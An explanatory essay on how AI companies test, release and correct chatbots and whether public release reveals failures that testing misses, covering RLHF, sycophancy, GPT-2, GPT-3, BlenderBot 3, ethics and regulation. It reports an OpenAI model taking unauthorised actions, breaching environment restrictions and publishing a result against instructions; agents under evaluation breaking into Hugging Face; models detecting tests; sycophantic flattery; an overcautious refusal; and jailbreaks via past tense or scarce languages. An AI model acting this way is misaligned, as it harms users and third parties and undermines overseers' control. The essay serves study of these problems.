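# Whether releasing generative AI to the public reveals failures that testing misses, and whether human feedback and guardrails fix them

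## How chatbots are tested, released and corrected

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from very large collections of existing material. The best known are chatbots. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, answers questions, drafts letters, writes software and discusses whatever its users bring up. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems each week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts.

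Chatbots present falsehoods as fact, flatter people who need correcting, and sometimes give dangerous advice. Companies test each new version before releasing it, but users still find faults that the testers missed. The companies say that some of these faults appear only in real use, and that user feedback and protective limits on the product then fix them. Critics answer that many of the faults were foreseeable, that the public is harmed before they are found, or that the fixes leave the cause in place.

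### From training to a candidate for release

A chatbot is built around a model, the program that turns a user's input (the prompt) into an answer. The company adds a chat window, web search, filters and other parts to make a complete system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses models such as GPT-5. Faults can occur in the model or in the parts around it, and the company can repair either.

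Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge but no settled manner of answering. Post-training supplies the manner. Developers first show the model good answers to imitate, written by people or by earlier models. Then they usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which works in three steps:

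1. People judge a large number of answers, often by picking the better of two.
2. Developers use those judgments to train a second program, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer that nobody has yet read.
3. The chatbot produces answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

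Human feedback comes from paid raters and ordinary users. A rater might read two replies to a question about red wine on a carpet and mark the better one, following the company's written guidelines. A user might tap the thumbs-down button because a recipe left out the oven temperature. Users know what they wanted, and there are millions of them, but they give no reason when they tap the button, and a thumbs-up from someone who has not checked the answer shows only that they liked it. Raters make mistakes too. Bengio and colleagues call human approval "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour" and give the example of a chatbot that praises the quiet atmosphere of a user's haiku but never mentions that the last line has a syllable too many. This tendency to put pleasing users ahead of accuracy or their own interests is called sycophancy.

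In practice a company combines several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind them: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI published the paper after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. The paper describes in unusual detail how one company decided whether to release a model.

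### The steps before release, and what each can show

Testers look for failure modes. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) define these as recurring patterns of breakdown, in the technology or in how people build and use it, that contribute to harm or the risk of it. In one of their scenarios, a cook asks a chatbot for nut-free recipes because a friend has an allergy, and the chatbot suggests a dish made with a cereal that contains nuts, without any warning. If the chatbot regularly fails to connect a stated restriction with the ingredients it lists, this is a failure mode rather than an isolated error, and a company can test for it.

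OpenAI's review in May 2025 began with offline evaluations, in which the company runs a fixed set of prompts through the model and scores the answers. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. They are easy to repeat, which makes them good for comparing a new version with the old one, but they involve no live users and test only what somebody thought to include. The tests can also become too easy. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, OpenAI explains that its earlier standard tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models passed nearly all of them. It therefore built harder tests around real conversations in which existing models had fallen short. The company warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average use, so they do not show how likely a user is to get a bad answer.

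Besides scoring the model, staff ran expert spot checks, which they called "vibe checks". Experienced employees who knew the Model Spec well talked to the new model and judged whether it seemed helpful and respectful. They can notice a change of tone that no existing test measures, but a handful of specialists are a poor sample of the public. They cannot estimate how often a fault will occur, and they have only their impressions to set against the test scores at the release meeting.

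OpenAI could stop a launch based on its safety evaluations. In 2025 these dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, but they also covered answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For its most capable models, OpenAI looked for abilities that might help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It also tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. A model could therefore pass the safety evaluations and still have a serious fault of another kind.

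In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI used both staff and outsiders to red-team its most capable models and the products that introduced new risks, so it did not red-team every update. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it, and an unsuccessful campaign proves little. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

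Next, the company ran a small A/B test. It gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use with those for the old version. This was the first stage to involve real people using the chatbot for their own purposes, but the company saw their responses as totals. Totals can show that users liked the new version or came back more often, but not whether its answers were true. They are also a poor guide to slow effects. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's first explanation of the April episode, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

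An A/B test is a small deployment, because the people in it are the product's actual users. A company that needs real users to find a fault therefore does not necessarily need to release the product to all of them.

After full rollout makes the model available to everyone, the company watches usage and complaints. If something is wrong, it can go back to the previous version, retrain the model, or add a guardrail, which is a measure that limits what the system says or does in use. For example, a bank can instruct its website assistant not to recommend particular shares, and a developer can train a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Guardrails can also fail. In another scenario from Li and colleagues, an author asks for a story with children in it and the chatbot refuses, as if the request were improper.

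User complaints also miss some failures, because people can only report what they notice. Li and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States and found wide awareness of failures visible in the answers, such as hallucinations. But many participants did not recognise failures that come from the developer's earlier choices, such as how it collected its data.

OpenAI has added to this list of steps since 2025. It committed to letting behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, block a launch, and it planned an optional early trial for volunteers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety documentation for an October update, covers tests with simulated users in mental distress, tests for users under 18, and performance in cases that users had flagged. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a stage with its own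 testing and monitoring. That month the company also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would assess its models' alignment (whether they act as intended), safeguards and monitoring.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves to be relied on, judged by its accuracy, consistency, safety and honesty about its limits. Trust is the user's willingness to rely on it. Users can trust a system more than it deserves, or less, as when someone who caught one error last year ignores good answers now.

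In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, confirming a user's mistaken beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the others on standard benchmarks. A user who takes warmth as a sign of competence would trust these models more even though they are less reliable. Many people already rely on automated systems more than the systems' records warrant, a tendency called automation bias.

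Approval ratings indicate something about how much people like a chatbot and perhaps how much they trust it, but they are weak evidence that it has become more reliable. A company that trains on them may be improving the chatbot's appeal instead of its reliability.

### Four ways to miss a failure

When a company says its tests missed a failure, it may mean any of four things, with very different consequences for the claim that release was necessary.

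Some failures may surface only after release because nobody tested for them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It created test sets for mental health and for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT only with an update that October. Tests designed for users under 18 first appeared in OpenAI's documentation in August 2026. Bengio and colleagues take the warm-model experiment to imply that some harms surface only during deployment, but the experimenters found the errors, which standard benchmarks had missed, by looking for them in a study.

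Testing can also miss a failure because it is too rare. If a chatbot does something harmful once in ten million conversations, a test of one million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a case. If 700 million people each held one conversation a week, the same fault would occur about 70 times a week. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that helps with more common faults, in which the company takes the openings of real past conversations, has the unreleased model generate the next reply, and examines the results. Even this method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Red teamers can still search for a rare failure if they have some idea what it looks like, so rarity is a good excuse only for missing failures that nobody had reason to suspect.

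Some failures depend on real users or real conditions. People return to a chatbot for weeks, tell it about their lives, and find uses for it that its makers had not planned for. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year before. A model with web access also encounters pages that did not exist when it was tested. A model may also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model classified conventional test material as an evaluation almost every time, compared with about 5% of the time for real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its usual behaviour will appear only in real use or a very realistic simulation of it.

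Finally, a company may release a product even though someone has noticed a problem. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because the A/B results were good. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting its automated tests and A/B results over its testers' judgement.

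Only a failure's rarity or its dependence on real conditions supports the claim that it could not have been found without release. If nobody tested for the failure, a better test might have caught it. If somebody noticed it and was overruled, the company had been warned and made the wrong decision. If the failure depended on real conditions, finding it required some real use, but a trial with a few thousand informed volunteers might have been enough.

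Actual cases can be hard to sort, and one case can fit under two headings. The April update fits two because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and its testers had misgivings. A company may also reply that nobody tested for a failure because nobody could have imagined it until the public began using the product in a new way. That is sometimes true, and it can be checked against what people inside and outside the company had written about the failure beforehand.

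### The questions in dispute

The companies and their critics disagree about three questions. One is the factual question of whether release reveals failures that testing cannot, and how many of the known failures were of that kind.

Another question is who should bear the harm from failures found after release. Someone can believe that release reveals things no test could and still think the wrong people are being harmed. Users who get bad advice at least chose to use the product, but many of the people harmed did not. Bengio and colleagues give the example of victims of sexual images made with AI without their consent, whose harm never appears in the developer's accounts. They also note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

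After a correction, a company can show that a chatbot no longer gives the answer that caused the complaint, but it is much harder to show that the tendency behind the answer has gone. Researchers have found chatbots that refuse a harmful request in English but comply when it is made in a language that was scarce in their training data.

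## The case for learning from release

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing models in steps and applying what is learned from their use to the next step. OpenAI has argued for it for years, on the grounds that AI will probably keep getting more capable and will reach the public sooner or later. A company could keep its models in the laboratory until it has something very powerful, then release it to people who have never used anything like it. Or it could release weaker versions along the way, while mistakes do less harm. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, OpenAI chose the gradual route, to reduce situations in which society has only "one shot to get it right". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) A gradual transition would also give people time to adapt and governments time to regulate.

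### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. It published a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases allowed time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

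Four outside research groups studied GPT-2 during those months, including the then unreleased full version. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its writing. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had warned in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plans. In November it published the full model, reporting in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

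Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI a chance to stop. But much of what it learned came from research it had arranged, some of it on an unreleased model, and monitoring public use turned up little. The company admitted it could not see every threat. It also had less control over the timing than its schedule suggests. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced plans to publish a copy.

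### What GPT-3's users did

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages of increasing model size, but expanded GPT-3's audience instead. From June 2020, developers and researchers reached GPT-3 through an API, which let their software send prompts to the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore see how people used the model and cut off anyone who abused it. The company began with a private trial and widened access as it grew more confident that it could catch misuse.

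OpenAI found that it had focused on the wrong risks, or at least given them the wrong weight. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage and seven colleagues at the company wrote that they had prepared for risks such as political disinformation and malicious software. But they stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

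OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles. A pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and the team came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater danger. Published benchmarks were also a poor match for what the team saw. Some used multiple-choice questions, for example, although customers were using GPT-3 to write. OpenAI built new tests and filters in response.

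This is good evidence that use can correct a company's view of the risks, but weaker evidence that nobody could have judged them better beforehand. Brundage and colleagues mention some misuses they had not anticipated and others they had anticipated but "didn't expect to be so prevalent", and they don't say how many there were of each. Testers can imagine medical spam without knowing how much of it there will be. The lesson about length came from a pilot with a few customers, before OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone who wanted it.

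### Four premises

By April 2023 OpenAI had drawn a general conclusion from this experience. It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but it wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. It went further in its 2025 principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*. There it argued that if AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

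The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can foresee all the uses that people will find for a general-purpose model.
2. Real use reveals failures that tests miss.
3. Lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.
4. The harm at each step is small, and the company can reverse it.

If all four are true, holding a model back is dangerous too. Its faults stay hidden while the company builds a more powerful model in the same way, and the public encounters them later, when they matter more. This argument is OpenAI's best reply to people who see release as the reckless option.

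OpenAI also argues for wide access for a reason that does not depend on finding faults. In *Built for broad benefit*, from June 2026, it argues that concentrated power makes societies fragile, so many people should be able to use AI. Someone could accept that argument and still want more testing before release.

### BlenderBot 3 and its hostile users

The ways people used GPT-3 support the claim that users do unforeseen things with a model. How much the public adds to testing is easier to measure with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 largely to find out. It was a research demonstration for adults in the United States. Users had to acknowledge that it might make untrue or offensive statements, and they could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta AI argued that researchers "can't possibly predict or simulate every conversational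 scenario" in the laboratory.

Hearing reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (2022) that within days of its release, Meta's chatbot was repeating antisemitic stereotypes and giving uncertain answers about whether Joe Biden was president. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies painful to see but defended public demonstrations as necessary for building robust chatbots.

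In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later analysed more than 227,000 of the conversations. Using an automatic classifier, they estimated that about 30% of participants had sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot. Inappropriate replies were about four times as common in these participants' conversations (2.4%, against 0.6% in the rest). Meta had seen much less hostility in a small trial before launch, for which it recruited people through advertisements. Those participants had not yet read news stories and social media posts about BlenderBot, and they talked far less about divisive politics or Meta.

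So a small trial misled Meta, and a larger one might not have helped if people behaved differently because of the publicity. Testers could have imitated hostile users, and Meta warned at launch of offensive replies, but it did not know how many hostile users there would be or what they would say.

Meta then used the conversations to improve the chatbot. Adding the raw conversations to the training data brought little or no gain, because they mixed good and bad replies. The chatbot improved only after paid raters judged a sample and Meta trained a reward model partly on their judgments. On a set of ordinary conversations, raters judged 94.4% of the new version's replies good, up from 85.3% for the old one.

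Meta also retrained the filter that screens out unsafe replies. On conversations from the public release, its score rose from 51 to 98 out of 100, on a measure that combines the share of unsafe replies a filter catches with the share of flagged replies that are unsafe. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the old filter had already screened those conversations and the unsafe replies left in them were the ones it had missed. On three of four older test sets the scores barely changed, and on the fourth the score fell from 86 to 79.

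Users' own reports were of limited use. Users flagged about 0.1% of replies as inappropriate, while raters found 1.1%, and raters judged nearly half of the flagged replies to be good. *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) offers one reason users flagged so few. The researchers watched 40 people use the chatbot and found that giving feedback meant interrupting the conversation. "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," one participant told them. The public mainly contributed conversations, and Meta still had to pay people to find many of the faults in them.

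### When lessons stop carrying over

Whether lessons carry over from one system to the next depends on how AI improves. In its 2025 principles, OpenAI explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, each offering a chance to learn about the next.

Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected to this account of GPT-2. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025), he argued that the 2019 release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and was not based on expecting a sudden leap. He worried that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone urging caution, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to override a default of "just keep shipping".

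OpenAI's documents from 2019 support Brundage on the main point, because they show that the company released GPT-2 in steps and made the last step depend on what it found. The other side has some support too. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research before it reached AGI, and that OpenAI was creating one. Practising for AGI was evidently part of the motive, though that doesn't mean OpenAI expected AGI to arrive overnight. The dispute matters because iterative deployment includes holding something back until the evidence comes in if GPT-2 is an example to follow, but leans towards release if GPT-2 was a mistake.

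Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would always be so similar to earlier ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts several past models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, as plausible jumps, and he expects the most important jumps are still to come. Safety methods that worked on earlier models might fail on a more capable one, which could also do more damage when they fail. Mowshowitz still favours iterative deployment for now, provided that a company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop".

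OpenAI concedes some of this in its principles, where it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for release when that case most needs to be strong. After a large jump in capability, a record of safe releases provides little evidence about the new model.

### Harm that a recall cannot undo

Whether a company can reverse a release depends first on what it has released. If a model runs on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025. If the company publishes the weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), anyone can keep a copy. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that developers can be bolder with models whose weights they keep private. But private weights can leak. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion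 only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Withdrawing a model stops it from causing further harm but does not help someone who has already followed its bad advice. Whether that person agreed to the risk is a separate question. Withdrawal also does not undo a release's effect on competitors. Mowshowitz points out that ChatGPT set off a surge of interest and spending across the industry, which OpenAI could not have reversed by closing the website.

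Small harms can also add up when hundreds of millions of people use a product, and some harms are large the first time they occur. If a model could give one malicious person decisive help with a biological weapon, a company could not sensibly release it to find out. OpenAI accepts that the policy has limits. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment, such as "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. The 2025 principles mention alternatives for riskier models, such as restricting them to trusted users, or releasing tools an AI has developed while keeping the AI itself inside the company.

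### A model that stayed inside the company

OpenAI's most detailed recent example of learning from use came from limited internal use rather than a public release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model OpenAI built to work on its own for very long periods. While the company monitored its use, the model took actions that nobody had authorised, some of which violated the restrictions on its working environment. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour.

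OpenAI paused access. It wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows an entire task and can pause it for the user to inspect. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

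The replays could not reproduce the original situations exactly, and OpenAI was evaluating its own fixes. Still, the company found a serious problem, stopped, and changed both the model and its safeguards before widening access, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work.

Two details complicate the broader argument. First, earlier, weaker models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying, so experience with them had been a poor guide. Second, OpenAI could not undo everything the model did. The model once posted a research result publicly, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the result and used it in their own work. The post seems to have caused no harm, but one containing confidential or dangerous material could have.

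OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience supports limited, monitored use by people who can stop the model, but it does not by itself support mass release, because the public never had access. The unauthorised post came during an internal evaluation on a public benchmark, so a longer and more realistic test can sometimes reveal such failures. BlenderBot 3 is better evidence that mass use uncovers failures that limited use cannot, because its publicity brought hostile users.

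## The case against testing on the public

Even if mass use uncovers faults that nothing else would, a critic can object that most of the people uncovering them never agreed to take part. Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, made this objection in The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (2023), after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had defended "gradual iterative deployment" at a developer conference. Mizrahi argued that nobody would take a drug company seriously if it said the same about a drug with known safety problems, because drug companies must test on informed volunteers and make a case for safety before they sell to everyone else. He wanted AI companies to carry the same burden of proof.

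OpenAI built new tests and filters after watching people misuse GPT-3, so Mizrahi overstated his case when he wrote that repeatedly releasing products with known safety problems "does nothing" to address them. But a company can learn a great deal from an experiment and still have been wrong to run it on the public.

### Known faults and other people's losses

Some critics doubt that the companies were discovering much. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the centre's advice that Microsoft and its rivals keep planned products in the lab until they are "fully tested and made safe". It also quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, who disagrees: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Taken literally, the centre's standard would keep every chatbot off the market,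 because no company can fully test a product that will discuss anything.

A more modest complaint is that companies skip precautions they could take. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, said that companies were "experimenting in the wild" instead of taking time to reduce risks before deployment. In June 2024 Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* blamed recent embarrassments at Microsoft and Google on "known flaws, not surprise problems". Axios had some evidence that this was more than hindsight. Google had been trying out its AI search summaries on many users for months, with errors throughout, before it offered them widely. If so, a limited trial had revealed the problem and Google expanded the product anyway.

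Axios attributed the rush to release AI to competition, with hundreds of billions of dollars pouring into the field, and reported that many executives think being early matters most because a company can always apologise and fix the bugs later. Such a company benefits from calling its product an experiment. Some Google employees told Bloomberg that their leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of products labelled "experiments". Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, responded to the Bloomberg report in 2023 with *This Is An Experimental Blog Post*. It satirically proposed releasing woolly mammoths into city neighbourhoods and porcelain shops because zoos could not give a complete picture of how they would behave. The satire suggests that although testing is incomplete, this does not justify releasing a product to the public.

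Many of the people affected are not users. In Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, Linnet Taylor points to students who cheat in exams with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs citing nonexistent cases. Teachers and judges have to deal with the results. Taylor objects that regulation makes individuals responsible for safety when they are the subjects of an experiment "being conducted across society".

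Companies, meanwhile, use chatbots to collect personal data for training, under privacy policies that people struggle to read but must accept to use the service, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*. Joost Mollen, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, writes that companies decide what to study and may keep the findings to themselves. But Mollen (2025) also argues in *LLMs beyond the lab* that research in real settings yields knowledge about language models that laboratories cannot provide, which makes his worries about who controls that knowledge harder to dismiss.

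### Collingridge's dilemma

The dispute predates generative AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that control is slow because people and institutions have by then adapted to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct control.

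Both sides can cite Collingridge. He favoured trial and error, which supports releasing a product in small steps and watching the effects when nobody can foresee them. But he wanted the trials to be easy to correct, and his remedies included keeping several technical options open and managing how far a technology becomes entrenched. OpenAI could withdraw one bad version of ChatGPT within days. It would be much harder to withdraw chatbots altogether from the schools, offices and friendships that have come to depend on them, and this is the kind of irreversibility that worried Collingridge.

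People who don't yet understand a new product may still understand similar ones. Genus and Stirling note that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from a class of similar decisions. For example, Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that regulators can already learn from the history of social media about outside auditing, privacy and commercial incentives.

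### Van de Poel's conditions and a chatbot launch

Ibo van de Poel, another Delft philosopher, asks when it is acceptable to experiment on society with a new technology. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he calls a technology experimental if there is too little experience of its use to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass, a computer worn as glasses, was experimental in this sense, but a bridge of a known design is not. Some philosophers whom Mollen cites object that calling every new technology an experiment makes the word too broad to explain anything. That objection is weaker when a company defends a release by what it expects to learn from it.

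Van de Poel derives 16 conditions for technology from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Each condition is an obligation that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. A typical chatbot launch does best on the conditions that also suit the company and worst on those that would give other people a say or a remedy.

The medical rule of informed consent needs adapting for new technologies. Earlier writers on engineering ethics had proposed that everyone affected by a new technology should give informed consent. Van de Poel finds this unworkable because a company cannot identify everyone affected or inform people about risks that nobody knows. Individual consent would also let one person veto a technology however much it benefited everyone else. He instead asks that people be informed, that they be able to influence the experiment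 and withdraw from it, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it.

A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes partly informs its users. Ratings give them a little influence over later training, but none over whether the company launches the product. Users can stop using the chatbot, but Mollen asks how someone can opt out of a system that an employer or a government office has adopted. No elected body or regulator approved the launch of ChatGPT.

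To contain the risks, van de Poel expects developers to exhaust other reasonable ways of learning, such as laboratory and field tests, before they turn to the public, and then to limit the risks and scale up deliberately. OpenAI's gradual widening of access to GPT-3 fits this well, and so does a small A/B test if the company has already done the testing it could do without users, but offering an update to hundreds of millions of people at once does not. Van de Poel also rules out experiments that lock society into one technology or weaken its ability to recover from surprises. Taylor's worry about false information bears on that ability, because a society that loses its shared ways of checking facts will find it harder to notice its other mistakes.

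Monitoring is the easiest condition for companies to meet, at least in part, because they can study conversations on a scale no drug trial could match. But van de Poel wants monitoring to respect privacy, and Belli points out that people tell chatbots secrets and medical details that social media companies could only infer. Conversations also reveal little about people outside them, such as a teacher who marks an essay written by a chatbot.

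Companies that run the model on their own computers can usually also stop the experiment. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, a paper on the same idea, treats this ability as part of what makes a launch a genuine experiment. Repairing the model is harder than stopping it. Mollen contrasts language models with cars and toasters, which engineers can redesign to fix a particular fault. An organisation that only pays for access to someone else's model cannot change it at all.

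Two other conditions are less demanding than they sound. Van de Poel requires a reasonable expectation of social benefit, which most chatbots would meet. He doesn't require proof that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can calculate that for a technology whose risks are unknown. It must also be clear who is responsible for setting up, monitoring and stopping the experiment, which is simple when a company runs its own chatbot and harder when another business builds a product on the company's model.

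A typical launch does worst on fairness. Van de Poel would keep vulnerable people out of the experiment, give them extra protection, or ensure that they particularly benefit. Mollen observes that a company can do little of this if it does not know who its users are. OpenAI documented no tests designed for users under 18 until nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. Mollen also fears that developers will run trials where oversight is weakest, which would expose the least protected people to the most risk. Finally, van de Poel asks for harm to be reversible or, failing that, compensated. The Declaration of Helsinki, a code for medical research, provides for compensation and treatment when research injures someone, but a person injured after following a chatbot's advice generally has to sue.

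### The costs of holding back

Companies can reply that delay hurts people too. A chatbot might help a student who cannot afford a tutor or a patient who did not understand the doctor, and longer testing keeps it from them. Medical ethics takes this kind of harm into account. The Declaration of Helsinki allows unproven but promising treatments where no effective one exists. Van de Poel lists this provision but does not apply it to technology. He also cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that efforts to prevent every foreseeable risk often leave people less able to cope with unforeseen ones.

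The drug comparison is also less strict than Mizrahi's conclusion suggests. As he mentions, researchers keep studying a drug after its approval to learn about long-term effects and larger populations. A drug also has a few stated uses that a trial can cover, while nobody can list all the uses of a chatbot in advance.

These are good reasons against waiting for certainty, but weaker ones against the trial with informed volunteers that Mizrahi proposed, which would give some people the tool early. The benefits and harms also often fall on different people, and a student's gain does not compensate a stranger whom someone else's chatbot has defamed.

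Testing a model privately can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November California claimed in a lawsuit that the attack had been foreseeable. Like the users of a faulty chatbot, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in an experiment. But the attack is a reason for better containment during tests, not for earlier release.

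### What the law requires after release

The European Union's AI Act applies its fullest monitoring rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. Providers must track a system's performance throughout its life, report serious malfunctions, and correct or withdraw the system. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists monitoring and incident reporting among the high-risk duties, which were to begin in summer 2026. The EU has since postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the main requirements on uses listed in the Act, and ComplexDiscovery gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

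A general chatbot comes mainly under separate rules for general-purpose models. These have applied since 2 August 2025, and the amendment did not delay them, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The amendment also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

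California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. They must also send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

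California's reporting duty is narrow. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that it covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that reports go to the state, not the public. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that it also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. A developer might not have to report a chatbot that invented legal cases or flattered millions of users. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that even the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which had disclosed the break-in voluntarily, then asked the state to toughen the law.

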